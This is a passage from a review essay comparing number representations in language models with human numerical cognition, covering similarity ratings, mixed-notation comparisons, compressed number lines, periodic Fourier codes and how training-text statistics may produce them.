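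Shah and colleagues also tested the number line more directly. They arranged the nine numbers along one dimension so that the distances between them matched the measured similarities as closely as possible, then correlated the positions with the numbers' logarithms. The average correlation was 0.56. It reached 0.83 for digits in GPT-2 but fell to −0.24 in the last layer of BERT. The low average means that the numbers often didn't fall into a clean order on one dimension. It isn't evidence for even spacing, because an evenly spaced line would score about 0.95. However, this kind of scaling can also settle on a poor arrangement when a better one exists.

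The numbers 2 and 9 were furthest from their expected positions. Shah and colleagues offer explanations unrelated to magnitude: 2 has a special status even in languages with very few number words, and 9 is common in prices.

The assumption linking similarity to response time is also questionable, because the models in this study were only given single numbers and never compared them. Krajcsi and colleagues argue that even in people, the distance effect for digits comes from the digits' associations with "large" and "small", not from overlapping magnitudes. If they are right, a model whose vectors overlap for nearby digits would match human response times for a different reason.

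### The same numbers in different sentences

Hu, Niu and Varma repeated these measurements with numbers in sentences, using five sentences for each task, such as "I have a total of 3 apples" for quantity and "The number after two is three" for order. They took the vectors from three-quarters of the way through each model and reported results mainly for BERT and for Qwen2.5-Math, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 trained further on mathematical text. They found that the relations between the numbers 1 to 9 stayed largely stable across tasks while the vectors changed.

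To compare two tasks, the researchers rotated, shifted and rescaled one set of nine vectors to fit the other as closely as possible. The remaining mismatch averaged 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when they shuffled the numbers first.

BERT and Qwen2.5-Math both showed near-perfect distance and ratio effects. The similarity between two numbers' representations fell as the distance or ratio between the numbers grew, and lower similarity corresponds to faster responses in people. The size effect was consistent across tasks in BERT, but in Qwen2.5-Math it appeared only in sentences about "greater than" or the next number, not in those about "smaller than" or the previous number. Hu and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5-Math's processing depends more on the logic of a task than on magnitude.

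They used the same measure of size as Shah and colleagues. That measure favours a size effect whenever similarity falls with distance, so a missing size effect is more informative than a present one. The effect would vanish only if pairs of small numbers were more alike than pairs of large numbers the same distance apart, which is the reverse of the human pattern. However, the sentences could partly explain the missing effect, because each of these tasks mentions a second number before the one being measured, and the vector may contain traces of it.

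### Parity, primes and format

Hu and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5-Math represents magnitude separately from other properties of numbers. They used regression to find the direction in which magnitude increases, and took a second direction from the average vector for even numbers to the average vector for odd numbers. The angle between these directions was 88.8 degrees, almost a right angle. The angle between the magnitude direction and the direction separating primes from composite numbers was 68.8 degrees.

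When the directions for size and parity are at right angles, moving a number along one doesn't change its position on the other, so a later layer could read parity without interference from size. People seem to separate size and parity less completely. In the study by Murphy and colleagues, size still affected undergraduates' judgements when they were told to ignore it.

These angles partly follow from arithmetic. The odd digits from 1 to 9 and the even ones both average 5, so moving from one group to the other doesn't change the average size. The primes (2, 3, 5 and 7) average 4.25 and the composites (4, 6, 8 and 9) average 6.75, so moving from primes to composites also means moving to larger numbers. Hu and colleagues give a similar reason for the tilt. Unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles.

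One of the example sentences, "The set of odd numbers includes three", also poses a problem because the model reads the word "odd" before the number. The vectors for odd and even numbers might then differ because of that word rather than because the model represents 3 as odd. A sentence that doesn't mention parity would be a better test. The waves of period 2 in number embeddings are stronger evidence that models represent parity, since an embedding doesn't depend on the surrounding words.

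Both models represented digits and number words in separate regions but arranged the numbers similarly within each region. Hu and colleagues conclude that "3" and "three" do not fully converge on one meaning. The separation can't be complete, at least in Llama 3 8B, because Levy and Geva could decode many number words with probes trained only on numerals. The triple-code model of human number processing also assigns written digits and number words to different codes.

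### Asking a model how similar two numbers are

With similarity ratings, researchers don't have to choose a layer or a measure of distance between vectors. Marjieh and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. The prompt did not define "similar".

They compared the ratings with edit distance and with a distance based on logarithms. Apart from a tiny correction to allow for 0, their formula for the second is

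d(a, b) = 1 − exp(−|ln a − ln b|),

which simplifies to 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger. For example, 231 and 331 have a similarity of 0.70 on this measure, and 331 and 357 have a similarity of 0.93. A good fit therefore means that ratings follow the ratio of the numbers. This resembles the ratio effect in people, but a model could judge ratios without having a logarithmic line.

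Marjieh and colleagues then put each number in the prompt into programming notation that marks it as either a whole number, as in int(331), or a string of characters, as in str(331). The table shows how much of the variation in ratings each measure explained, averaged over the models.

| Prompt | Logarithmic distance alone | Edit distance alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain number | 61% | 21% | 73% |
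| int() | 65% | 16% | 72% |
| str() | 41% | 31% | 62% |

The two measures overlap because numbers that are close in value often share digits. With plain numbers, edit distance adds 12 percentage points to what logarithmic distance alone explains. The labels shifted the ratings in the expected directions, but both value and shared characters still affected the ratings under each label, so the models gave some weight to shared characters even when the prompt marked the numbers as integers.

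Spelling had more influence when numbers were written in unfamiliar notation. Marjieh and colleagues gave three of the models numbers in base 8 and base 4 (999 is 33213 in base 4). In Llama 3.1 70B, logarithmic distance explained 78 per cent of the variation in base 10 and edit distance explained 11 per cent. In base 4, the figures were 34 and 37 per cent. The model may have relied more on the characters in base 4 only because it couldn't reliably convert numbers like 33213 to quantities.

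Both influences also appear inside Llama 3.1 8B. Marjieh and colleagues trained one linear probe to predict logarithmic distance from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, and another to predict edit distance. The first probe's predictions correlated at 0.92 with logarithmic distance and the second's at 0.65 with edit distance, although each also correlated somewhat with the other measure.

In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues used the same method with 12 models and the numbers from 1525 to 2524, which all have four digits, so the ratings couldn't depend on length. Logarithmic distance predicted most models' ratings better than the two alternatives, edit distance and a distance measured from the year 2025. The comparison didn't include the plain difference between the numbers, which would be hard to distinguish from logarithmic distance over such a short range.

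When Li and colleagues called the same numbers years, most models' similarity ratings best fitted distance measured from 2025. The models rated years as more alike the further they were from the present, in either direction. A single word in the prompt changed which numbers the models rated as similar, so it is doubtful that similarity ratings reveal one fixed code.

Studies by Shepard and by Murphy showed that people's ratings also depend on the instructions, but people mostly rated the similarity of single digits. Edit distance is uninformative for single digits because any two different digits are one replacement apart. Marjieh and colleagues did not collect ratings from people, so their results don't show that people would ignore shared digits in longer numbers.

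### When the wrong number looks closer

Marjieh and colleagues also tested whether the influence of spelling could cause mistakes. They told each model that it needed a compound at a certain concentration and asked which of two test tubes was closer to that concentration. For a target of 331, the options might be 231 and 357. The first is 100 away but differs in only one digit, while the second is 26 away but differs in two.

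GPT-4o chose the wrong tube in 0.02 per cent of cases, Llama 3.1 70B in 11 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B in 37 per cent. With five-digit numbers, these rates rose to 0.4, 19 and 47 per cent, so Llama 3.1 8B did little better than guessing.

GPT-4o hardly ever chose the wrong tube, even though its similarity ratings followed string similarity much more closely than those of Llama 3.1 70B. In base 10, edit distance explained 36 per cent of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings, against 11 per cent in Llama's. The ratings may reflect how a model interprets a vague question about similarity more than how it handles a practical question with a right answer.

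A correct choice doesn't prove that a model used magnitude. The researchers always made the wrong option by lowering the target's first digit by 1, while the right option kept that digit, so a model could choose correctly every time by matching first digits. The errors are better evidence than the correct choices, because a model that compared quantities accurately wouldn't make them.

### Two notations

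Comparisons also become harder when the two numbers are written in different notations. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner asked models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. The models could compare two numbers in the same notation without error. With mixed notation and one worked example in the prompt, seven open models with seven or eight billion parameters were right only 50 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

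The researchers then trained a linear classifier to read the answer from the hidden state at the end of the question, and it was right 93.5 to 98.9 per cent of the time. The table gives the percentage correct for four of the models, including after fine-tuning (further training) on 8,000 questions of this kind.

| Model | Answers, one example | Answers, fine-tuned | Classifier on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
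| Llama 2 7B | 50.8 | 94.4 | 98.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0 | 95.7 | 96.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1 | 96.4 | 94.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.0 | 96.2 | 98.9 |

The paper's title attributes this gap to knowledge that the models can't express. That may go too far, because if the hidden state contains the logarithms of both numbers, a linear classifier only has to subtract one from the other, so it could be making the comparison itself. Yuchi and colleagues partly address this by testing the classifier against a second method, which uses separate probes to read each number's magnitude and then compares the two. In four of the seven models, the classifier was much better than this method with close pairs. The researchers infer that these models had already compared the numbers, but acknowledge that they didn't test whether the models use this information when they answer.

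It is also uncertain whether a model has one magnitude direction for both notations. In Mistral, a probe trained on both notations together was extremely accurate, but probes trained on one notation did much worse on the other, explaining only 56 per cent of the variation when transferred one way and 34 per cent the other way.

Some of the errors came from copying the position of the correct answer in the worked example. Llama 2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number, which was correct in the example. When the researchers swapped the example's two numbers, Llama 2 chose the first number every time. Adding examples with the correct answer in alternating positions removed this bias in both models. Fine-tuning raised the average score of all seven models from 57 to 92 per cent, which suggests that they already had most of what they needed but lacked a reliable way to apply it. Also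 training the hidden states to support the comparison during fine-tuning raised the average to 95 per cent, though it slightly lowered Llama 3.1's score.

Once position bias was reduced, the remaining errors looked more like people's, with more mistakes on numbers that were close together. Even with five examples, the smaller models were near chance when the numbers differed by less than about 7 per cent. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model that answers without long reasoning, was right 94 per cent of the time with one example, but only 75 to 85 per cent of the time on pairs this close. A model that wrote out its working could avoid the problem by first converting 5.7 × 10² to 570.

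Yuchi and colleagues also found that models whose first three layers contained more accurate information about magnitude tended to answer better. This comparison covers only seven models, so it is suggestive at most, but it fits Cacioli's finding that pushing hidden states along the magnitude direction had its largest effect in early layers.

### The step from 9 to 10

Language models represent numbers on opposite sides of 10 or 100 as further apart than their logarithms predict. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* compares this to categorical perception in people, who find two speech sounds easier to distinguish when they fall on opposite sides of a boundary such as the one between "b" and "p". In the six models tested, crossing from one digit to two explained an extra 5 to 27 per cent of the variation in distance. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as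 long as the average step between other neighbouring numbers.

Most of the models couldn't say whether a number had one digit or two. Only Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 switched clearly from one answer to the other as the numbers increased, and Qwen 2.5 switched at 11 or 12 instead of 10. People have no such difficulty, so the models differ from them here, although at least some of the failures came from models choosing an answer because of its position.

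Cacioli also partly tested the assumption that similarity predicts difficulty. Four of the models compared numerals with at least 99.9 per cent accuracy, so he measured confidence instead, using the gap between the logits of the two possible answers. If greater distance makes a comparison easier, pairs on opposite sides of 10 should produce a larger gap than pairs on the same side with the same ratio. They did in five of the six models. In Llama 3 8B, for example, the average gap was 8.39 for pairs on opposite sides and 7.77 for pairs on the same side.

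This only partly supports the assumption. The difference was reliable for ratios of roughly 1.35 to 1.8 but not for the closest pairs, such as 9 and 10. The sixth model, Phi 3.5, had the largest boundary effect in its hidden states but no detectable effect on its confidence. The five models that did show the effect may simply have used the rule that the longer of two whole numbers is larger, which makes pairs across the boundary easy to compare without a number line.

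Cacioli connects the jump with work by Hinrichs, Yurko and Hu (1981), who found that people's response times in comparing two-digit numbers change abruptly between decades, such as from the forties to the fifties. But Cacioli looked for jumps where a number gains a digit, which is a different boundary. The control position of 150 is closer to the human case, because the tens digit changes between 149 and 150. The jump there was very small, but this doesn't rule out jumps at decades, because if every decade had one, 150 would not stand out from 140 and 160. None of these studies tested people and models on the same boundary.

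### Left and right in a text model

People tend to associate small numbers with the left and large numbers with the right, which is known as the SNARC effect. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) reports this effect in GPT-3, along with a distance effect. The paper found no anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number mentioned beforehand.

GPT-3 cannot press response keys, so *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* had it answer in words. One instruction told the model to answer "left" if a number was smaller than a given value and "right" if it was larger, and another reversed the pairing. Other versions asked whether numbers were odd or even, as in the original human experiment, or assigned numbers and spatial words to the same response. Some versions used "down" and "up", because people also associate larger numbers with higher positions.

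An association between the words "small" and "left" would be enough to produce this result, even if the model did not represent numbers as positions on a line. Krajcsi and colleagues make the same objection to the human evidence. In people, the direction of the association varies with culture, and Arabic speakers who read from right to left show the reverse association. Repeating the test in Arabic would help show whether a model's association depends on the language of the prompt. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

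### Which errors people share

People and models both do worse when two numbers have similar values. This is the best-supported resemblance in behaviour, because it appears in GPT-4.1's answers and doesn't rely on treating vectors as response times. It is also the least specific, since any system that estimates two quantities with some error will confuse close ones more often, whether its number line is evenly spaced, logarithmic or spread over several directions. As the previous section showed, even a Weber fraction in the human range can come with errors that a noisy number line doesn't predict.

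Digits interfere with judgements of size in both people and language models, but apparently in different ways. People treat the units digit as a size, as the unit-decade compatibility effect showed. The models' errors in the test-tube task fit interference from edit distance, which ignores size. Replacing the first 3 in 331 with a 2 or a 9 counts as the same edit, though the first changes the value by 100 and the second by 600. However, the task wasn't designed to separate the two kinds of interference. A version in which the misleading option differed more in its first digit would show whether a model's errors depend on the size of the change.

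Language models differ most clearly from people in which tasks are easy for them. The students tested by Krajcsi and colleagues chose the wrong digit in 2.5 per cent of trials when responding quickly, while four of Cacioli's models were wrong in 0.1 per cent of trials or fewer. Yet the accuracy of models of the same size fell almost to chance when one number was in scientific notation, and some chose an answer by its position in the example. A person who understood both notations might be slow to compare 5.7 × 10² with 580, but would have no reason to choose the second number every time.

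## Why would training on text produce these codes?

A language model's number vectors have no particular arrangement before training, so the compressed line and the circles must come from the text the model reads, the design of the network or the procedure that trains it. The usual explanation for the line is that people write small numbers far more often than large ones. The explanation for the circles starts with people writing numbers in base ten.

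### Small numbers are common

In *Cross-Linguistic Regularities in the Frequency of Number Words*, Dehaene and Mehler (1992) examined how often people use numerals and ordinals in seven languages. Frequency fell as the numbers grew, with local peaks at reference numbers such as 10, 12, 15, 20, 50 and 100.

Web text has the same overall pattern. Cacioli extracted about six million mentions of the numbers 1 to 1,000 from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Frequency fell roughly as n^−0.77, so a number ten times larger appeared about a sixth as often. Number words fall off more steeply, at closer to n^−2. The first digits in Cacioli's sample also came within one or two percentage points of Benford's law, under which about 30 per cent of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent begin with 9.

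*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, adds that long numbers and scientific notation are rare in training text. This may partly explain why small models did so badly at comparing 5.7 × 10² with 580.

*Exploring Internal Numeracy in Language Models* (2024) found that the spacing of number embeddings in ALBERT, an early language model, was closer to logarithmic than linear, and that round numbers behaved unusually. The paper tentatively attributes both features to how often numbers occur.

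### Why a limited system would compress

The theory of efficient coding explains how frequency could lead to compression. Suppose a system has only 30 distinguishable states for the numbers from 1 to 1,000. A state reserved for numbers that rarely occur is mostly wasted, while a state that covers many common numbers leaves the system unable to tell them apart. The system therefore conveys the most information if it uses all its states equally often.

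If frequency falls as 1/n, numbers from 1 to 10 turn up about as often as numbers from 10 to 100 or from 100 to 1,000, so each range should get ten states. Equal ratios then take up equal space, which makes the line logarithmic. In general, the line's slope f′(n) should be proportional to p(n), where f(n) is the position of n on the line and p(n) is its frequency. When p(n) is 1/n, integrating the slope gives ln n.

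This rule treats all confusions as equally bad, but the best spacing changes if larger errors are worse. A fixed amount of noise on the line shifts the estimated number by an amount proportional to 1/f′(n), so the average error is proportional to the sum of p(n)/f′(n) over all numbers. For a line of fixed length, this sum is smallest when f′(n) is proportional to the square root of p(n).

Fechner derived his logarithm by assuming that relative change is what matters to the observer. Piantadosi (2016), in *A rational analysis of the approximate number system*, notes that later derivations made the same kind of assumption. Neither rule above needs this assumption, because the compression comes from the frequencies. The table shows how much of a line from 1 to 1,000 each rule gives to the ranges 1 to 10, 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000. A logarithmic line gives each range 33 per cent, and an evenly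 spaced line gives them 1, 9 and 90 per cent.

| Frequency falls as | Equal use of all states | Smallest average error |
|---|---|---|
| n^−0.77 (numbers in web text) | 18, 30 and 51% | 5, 19 and 77% |
| n^−1 | 33, 33 and 33% | 7, 22 and 71% |
| n^−2 (number words) | 90, 9 and 1% | 33, 33 and 33% |

Efficient coding therefore always predicts compression, but it predicts logarithmic spacing only for certain pairings of frequency and goal. Cacioli argues that any exponent between 0.5 and 1.5 produces approximately logarithmic spacing. That range seems too wide, since with an exponent of 0.5 the rule of equal use gives 71 per cent of the line to numbers above 100.

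Cacioli's counts correctly predict compression, but less than the models show. Under the rule of equal use, positions should grow as n^0.23, while the best fit to the models' distances had an exponent of about 0.01. However, the models' training text may have had different number frequencies from OpenWebText.

### Do models have a limit to work around?

People plausibly face such a limit, because a brain has a fixed number of neurons that can fire only so fast. Cheyette and Piantadosi, in *A unified account of numerosity perception*, calculated the best representation of quantity for a system with limited information capacity. That representation is exact for small numbers and approximate above a certain size. A single system could therefore explain why people recognise three dots at a glance but only estimate thirty, two abilities that researchers often assign to separate processes.

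A language model uses no metabolic energy and has no firing rates, and Cacioli treats this as a natural experiment. If models compress numbers anyway, the statistics of the text may be enough to produce the compression without biological constraints. But a model has limits too, since its vectors have a fixed length and its training is finite.

Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, might also have the same effect as a limit. It reduces a network's errors by changing its weights in small steps. *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning* argues that this procedure produces sensory representations similar to those that efficient coding predicts. For numbers, this might happen because training has many more chances to separate 2 from 3 than 802 from 803. But the work concerns vision, so applying it to numbers in text is a guess.

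One of Cacioli's own results fits poorly with efficient coding. *Endogenous precision of the number sense* explains that efficient coding theories predict that a system encodes frequent stimuli more precisely, and studies of how people perceive quantity have supported this. In all three language models, however, the hidden states of the most common numbers varied most from sentence to sentence, and this variation correlated with the logarithm of a number's frequency at 0.83 to 0.85. Common numbers may have more uses, so that the surrounding sentence affects the meaning of 1 more than the meaning of 700. If so, the variation isn't the kind of noise these theories describe.

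### Frequencies in four training corpora

If frequency causes the compression, models trained on different text should have differently spaced number lines. Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues tested this in *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models* (ICML 2026), using four documented training corpora and nine models trained on them. They counted how often each integer from 0 to 10,000 appeared in each corpus and fitted a power law, count(N) ∝ N^α, where a more negative α means that large numbers are rarer. For each model, they projected hidden states onto one dimension with principal component analysis and estimated a scaling factor β, where a smaller β means stronger compression.

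Models trained on corpora with flatter number frequencies had less compressed number lines, as efficient coding predicts. Models with less compressed lines were also more accurate at choosing the larger of two numbers.

Awad and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. The nine models share four corpora, so there are only four values of α to compare, and the corpora differ in much more than their integer counts. A corpus with more mathematics or computer code might contain more large numbers, and a model trained on it might also learn more about comparing them. A power law only roughly describes how often integers appear, since recent years such as 2019 are much more common than their size would suggest. As with the index that AlQuabeh and colleagues used, spacing measured along one principal component may partly reflect the number of digits.

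Even if number frequency were shown to affect spacing, that would not confirm efficient coding. Training rarely adjusts the vectors of rare numbers, so large numbers might lie close together just because the model has learned little about them. A stronger test would train the same model on a corpus and on an otherwise identical copy with some of the small numbers removed.

### Peaks without a model

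Fu and colleagues did run such experiments, but on the circles. They first counted how often each number from 0 to 999 appears in a body of web text. The Fourier transform of these counts has peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10, as does that of the embeddings in every pretrained model they examined.

Round numbers explain how this can happen. If people write 40, 50 and 60 more often than the numbers around them, the counts rise every ten numbers, and smaller rises at 45 and 55 would add to the peak at period 5. A model's embeddings could therefore have all three peaks even if the model stored only how common each number is. Finding the same peaks in many models, old and new, is thus weaker evidence that they have all learned the same arithmetic.

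Fu and colleagues prove that a peak is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to read a remainder. It is necessary because without any Fourier power at the period T and its fractions (T/2, T/3 and so on), the numbers with each remainder have the same average vector. A linear probe then has nothing to separate them by. To show that a peak is not sufficient, they construct a case in which each number has a single coordinate. For T = 10, it is

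e(n) = A × (last digit of n) + B × (n divided by 10, rounded down).

The table shows what happens when A is 5 and only B changes.

| | 47 | 57 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = 0.03 | 35.12 | 35.15 | 40.12 |
| B = 50 | 235 | 285 | 240 |

With the small B, all the numbers below 1,000 that end in 7 lie between 35 and 38, and all those that end in 8 lie between 40 and 43, so a classifier can easily tell the groups apart. With the large B, the numbers lie in their ordinary order, and the last digits run from 0 to 9 repeatedly. A linear classifier with ten labels can cut a line into at most ten stretches, each with one label. Every long stretch contains all the last digits about equally often, so the classifier can be right at most 10.9 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

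Yet the Fourier power at period 10 and its fractions is identical in both cases, because changing B shifts every group's average by the same amount.

The same thing happened in the LSTM described earlier, where the separation between groups, relative to the spread within them, was about a hundred times smaller than in the transformer. The network's design was partly responsible. When Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which let each layer add to a vector instead of replacing it, the LSTM's probe score rose from chance (0) to 39 for the last digit and 85 for parity, where 100 is perfect. A transformer and two newer recurrent designs, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, did well on the same text.

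### What makes remainders readable

To find out which features of the text matter, Fu and colleagues trained the same 300-million-parameter transformer several times on 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. In some runs they changed the numbers, and in others they left the text alone but restricted which tokens could influence one another. The table gives the probe's score for the last digit.

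| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers can interact | 77.2 |
| At most two numbers can interact | 53.0 |
| No numbers can interact | 45.0 |
| Text cut into pieces of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Text cut into pieces of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped for a sequence from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | chance |

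The Fourier peaks remained after every alteration, including the last, which kept only how often each number occurs. But with frequencies alone, the probe could not read the last digit. That requires information about which words and numbers occur together, and no single kind of co-occurrence accounts for the whole effect. The words around a number are enough for a score of 45.0, and including other numbers raises it. Even text cut into two-token pieces, where each token has only one neighbour, gives a score of 40.6.

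Other choices matter less. Replacing the more common AdamW training procedure with the newer Muon raised the transformer's score from 72.1 to 85.4 but slightly lowered Mamba-2's. Both the peaks and the probe scores grew smoothly during training, whereas small networks that learn modular addition often memorise their examples for a long time before circles suddenly appear.

Readable remainders may also be useful. The model trained on unaltered text later learned to add six- and nine-digit numbers faster than the model trained on text with randomly replaced numbers. But the second model's training text never used numbers sensibly, so a lack of readable remainders was probably not its only disadvantage.

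The 300-million-parameter models learned almost nothing about remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9, which a number's last digit doesn't reveal. Some larger models did learn them. In Llama 3 8B, the score was 99.8 for division by 3 but still at chance for 7. In DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, it was 98.8 for 3, 84.4 for 7 and 92.0 for 9. Decimal notation therefore can't be the only source of these codes in the largest models. Mathematical text or the seven-day week might also contribute, but Fu and colleagues did not trace the other sources.

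### Sums that wrap around

A model can also learn readable remainders from arithmetic alone. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on only addition problems, using a tokeniser that splits long numbers into blocks of three digits. To add 347,231 and 852,904, such a model has to add 231 and 904 to get 1,135, so the last block of the answer is 135 and the model carries 1. It then adds 347 + 852 + 1 = 1,200, so the next block is 200 and the model carries another 1.

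Each three-digit block of the answer is a sum that wraps around at 1,000. Circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 fit this task because these numbers divide 1,000. After training on numbers of up to nine digits, the models had sharp peaks at these periods and near-perfect probe scores, whichever training procedure the researchers used.

When every number and every answer fitted into one token, no sum wrapped around. The periods of the peaks then varied with the training procedure and the random starting point, and the probes stayed near chance. In another test, six-digit addition produced readable remainders with three-digit tokens but not with a tokeniser that gave most six-digit numbers their own token. Whether the task contains a cycle therefore depends on how the tokeniser splits the numbers, and learning to add is not enough to produce circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10.

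Fu and colleagues also changed the number base. With six-digit numbers in base 10, the models learned remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. In base 15, they learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary periods and the probes did no better than chance.

Their explanation is that a sum in base 10 splits into two smaller problems, because the remainders after division by 2 and by 5 together determine the last digit. Base 15 splits the same way, into 3 and 5. But 16 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, so a sum in base 16 can't be split into two independent problems that together determine the digit. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. A number in base 16 is still odd or even, and the parity of a sum still depends only on the parity of the numbers added, so a model could have learned the circle of period 2 there too.

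### How co-occurrence becomes a wave

The altered texts show that co-occurrence matters, but not why it should arrange numbers in waves. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, prove that it does this in word embedding models such as word2vec, an older method that learns one vector for each word. These models in effect summarise a large table with an entry for every pair of words i and j, approximately

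M(i, j) = log[P(i, j)/(P(i)P(j))],

where P(i, j) is how often the two words appear near each other and P(i)P(j) is how often they would do so by chance.

The main directions of the vectors are the table's eigenvectors. If each word has a value, we can replace it with the sum of all the words' values, weighted by the entries in that word's row. The values form an eigenvector if this multiplies them all by the same factor.

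Karkada and colleagues found that how often two months appear together depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. They call this translation symmetry. Now place the months around a circle and give the month at angle x the value cos x. The two months at a distance d on either side of it contribute in proportion to

cos(x + d) + cos(x − d) = 2 cos d cos x.

For every distance, the result is a multiple of cos x, so the wave keeps its shape and is an eigenvector, as is sin x. Together, the two waves place the months on a circle, even though the model never has to calculate with months. Shorter waves are also eigenvectors, but they have less weight when co-occurrence falls off smoothly with distance.

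Years and whole numbers don't return to their starting point. The words at each end have neighbours on only one side, so the waves no longer complete whole cycles. The theory then predicts an open curve with small ripples, and the researchers found this shape for historical years in both word embeddings and a large language model.

The pattern doesn't depend on the months appearing together. When Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence between two months from a table based on Wikipedia, the months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left out May, which is also a verb.) Words such as "ski" and "beach" are also tied to the seasons, and a handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months. Similarly, a model trained without any two numbers interacting could still learn something about last digits from the surrounding words.

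The theory explains the number line more directly than the circles of period 2, 5 and 10. If how often two integers appear together depended only on the difference between them, the result would be an open curve with no prominent period of ten. A circle of period 10 requires some part of the co-occurrence pattern to repeat every ten numbers, as it would if 20 appeared more often with 30 and 50 than with 33 or 48. People's preference for round numbers makes this likely, but Karkada and colleagues' experiments covered time and places, not integers. Their proof also applies only to models with one fixed vector per word, while a large language model adjusts its vectors to the context.

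The same argument suggests another source of compression. If how two numbers are used depends on their ratio rather than their difference, the symmetry holds for ln n, and the number line should be logarithmic.

### What the text carries over from people

Rinaldi and Marelli (2019), in *The use of number words in natural language obeys Weber's law*, compared the vectors of number words in word embedding models, where words that people use in similar contexts have similar vectors. They found that the similarity of two number words depended on the ratio of the numbers in a wide range of languages. They conclude that people draw on the approximate number system when they speak and write as well as when they perceive quantities.

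On that reading, language models inherit the compressed number line from people. People's compressed sense of number shapes how they use number words, and a model trained on their text learns the compression from that usage, without exposure to actual quantities.

A ratio effect in text need not be a trace of the approximate number system, because word frequency could also produce one. If number words become rarer as n^−2, the difference between the log frequencies of a and b is 2|ln a − ln b|, which depends only on their ratio. A vector that stored only a word's log frequency would therefore show a perfect ratio effect. Frequency can't be the whole explanation in Llama and Mistral, because Cacioli's 26 nouns were about as common as the test numbers and did not form a similar line.

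Text reflects some human choices about numbers. Base ten is a convention, and when Fu and colleagues changed the base, their models learned different periods. Dehaene and Mehler found local peaks in frequency at 12 and 15, which don't follow from base ten but fit a culture that counts in dozens and divides hours into quarters. *The compositional nature of number concepts* reports that in six languages, people use a number more often if it breaks down simply into small prime factors. It also models the whole pattern of frequencies, including the overall decline as numbers get larger, with a grammar that builds each number by adding and multiplying smaller ones. If this model is right, even simple counts of number words partly reflect how people put numbers together.

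The models, then, build their circular codes from people's system of notation and the habits that go with it. As far as anyone knows, these codes do not derive from any circle in the human mind.

### Inheritance or shared statistics

A rival explanation for the compressed line is that people and models resemble each other because both adapted to a world with more small quantities than large ones. A person sees two or three of something far more often than two or three hundred, and text reflects this because people write about what they see. Rinaldi and Marelli acknowledge that the frequencies of number words may simply reflect these environmental pressures. Dehaene and Mehler also considered an environmental explanation, along with the limits of people's number representations, the regularities of notation and flaws in how researchers sample text.

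Monkeys and other animals can't read, but they also find large quantities harder to tell apart. The compression in animals therefore doesn't come from written numbers, and in people it probably didn't start there either. The animal evidence doesn't settle why numbers appear in text as they do. An inherited sense of number could have shaped how people write, the world could have shaped both that sense and the writing, or both explanations could be partly right.

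To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to change where the statistics come from. Changing the numbers in a model's training text, as Fu and colleagues did, isn't enough, because both explanations predict that the model will follow its text. Researchers could train identical small transformers on two bodies of text in which every number appears equally often. One would be ordinary prose, and the other would be automatically generated descriptions of measurements, such as river levels, file sizes and traffic counts, so that instruments rather than people determined which numbers appeared together.

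The researchers would then measure the spacing between numbers with the same number of digits, to avoid confusing magnitude with length. If the line were clearly more compressed after training on prose, people's use of numbers would have added something beyond frequency, as inheritance predicts. If the two lines were equally compressed, a human sense of number would not be needed to explain the compression, and repeating the experiment with flatter frequencies would show whether frequency caused it.

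The shared explanation also predicts that people's sense of quantity should change if large quantities become common. Krajcsi and Kojouharova came close to testing this in an experiment where large arrays of dots were frequent. They found no detectable effect on errors, although one session is very short compared with a lifetime of seeing small groups.

Even instrument readings show human influence, because people choose the units and the readings come out in decimal digits, often rounded. The experiment would therefore be a better test of the source of the compression than of the source of the circles.

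## Does a different code mean a different concept of number?

A pocket calculator, a person using an abacus and a language model can all add 36 and 59 and get 95. Most people would say that the abacus user has a concept of number and that the calculator doesn't, so a correct sum can't settle the question for the model. One argument that the model's number concepts must be alien starts from its code instead:

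1. Language models encode numbers on circles.
2. People do not.
3. Two systems share a concept only if they share a code for it.
4. Language models therefore lack human number concepts.

Several models encode numbers on circles, but they also encode them along a line, and OLMo 2 32B adds accurately even though its embeddings show little sign of periodic patterns. It is plausible that people have no such circles, but no published study seems to have looked directly for a periodic number code in the brain.

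People also seem to have more than one code, so it is unclear what the third premise requires. In the triple-code model, the same person represents seven as a written digit, a word and a magnitude. If one matching code is enough for a shared concept, a language model with a compressed number line may already share number concepts with people. If every code has to match, many people don't share number concepts with each other, because some seem to compare digits by approximate magnitude while others rely on a separate system for symbols.

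The argument therefore relies mostly on the claim that systems must share a code to share a concept. Whether that is true depends on what a concept is.

### What is computed and how

The vision scientist David Marr argued that explaining an information-processing device requires three levels of description. The top level covers what the device computes and why, the middle level covers the code it uses and the steps it follows, and the bottom level covers its physical parts. His main example was a cash register.

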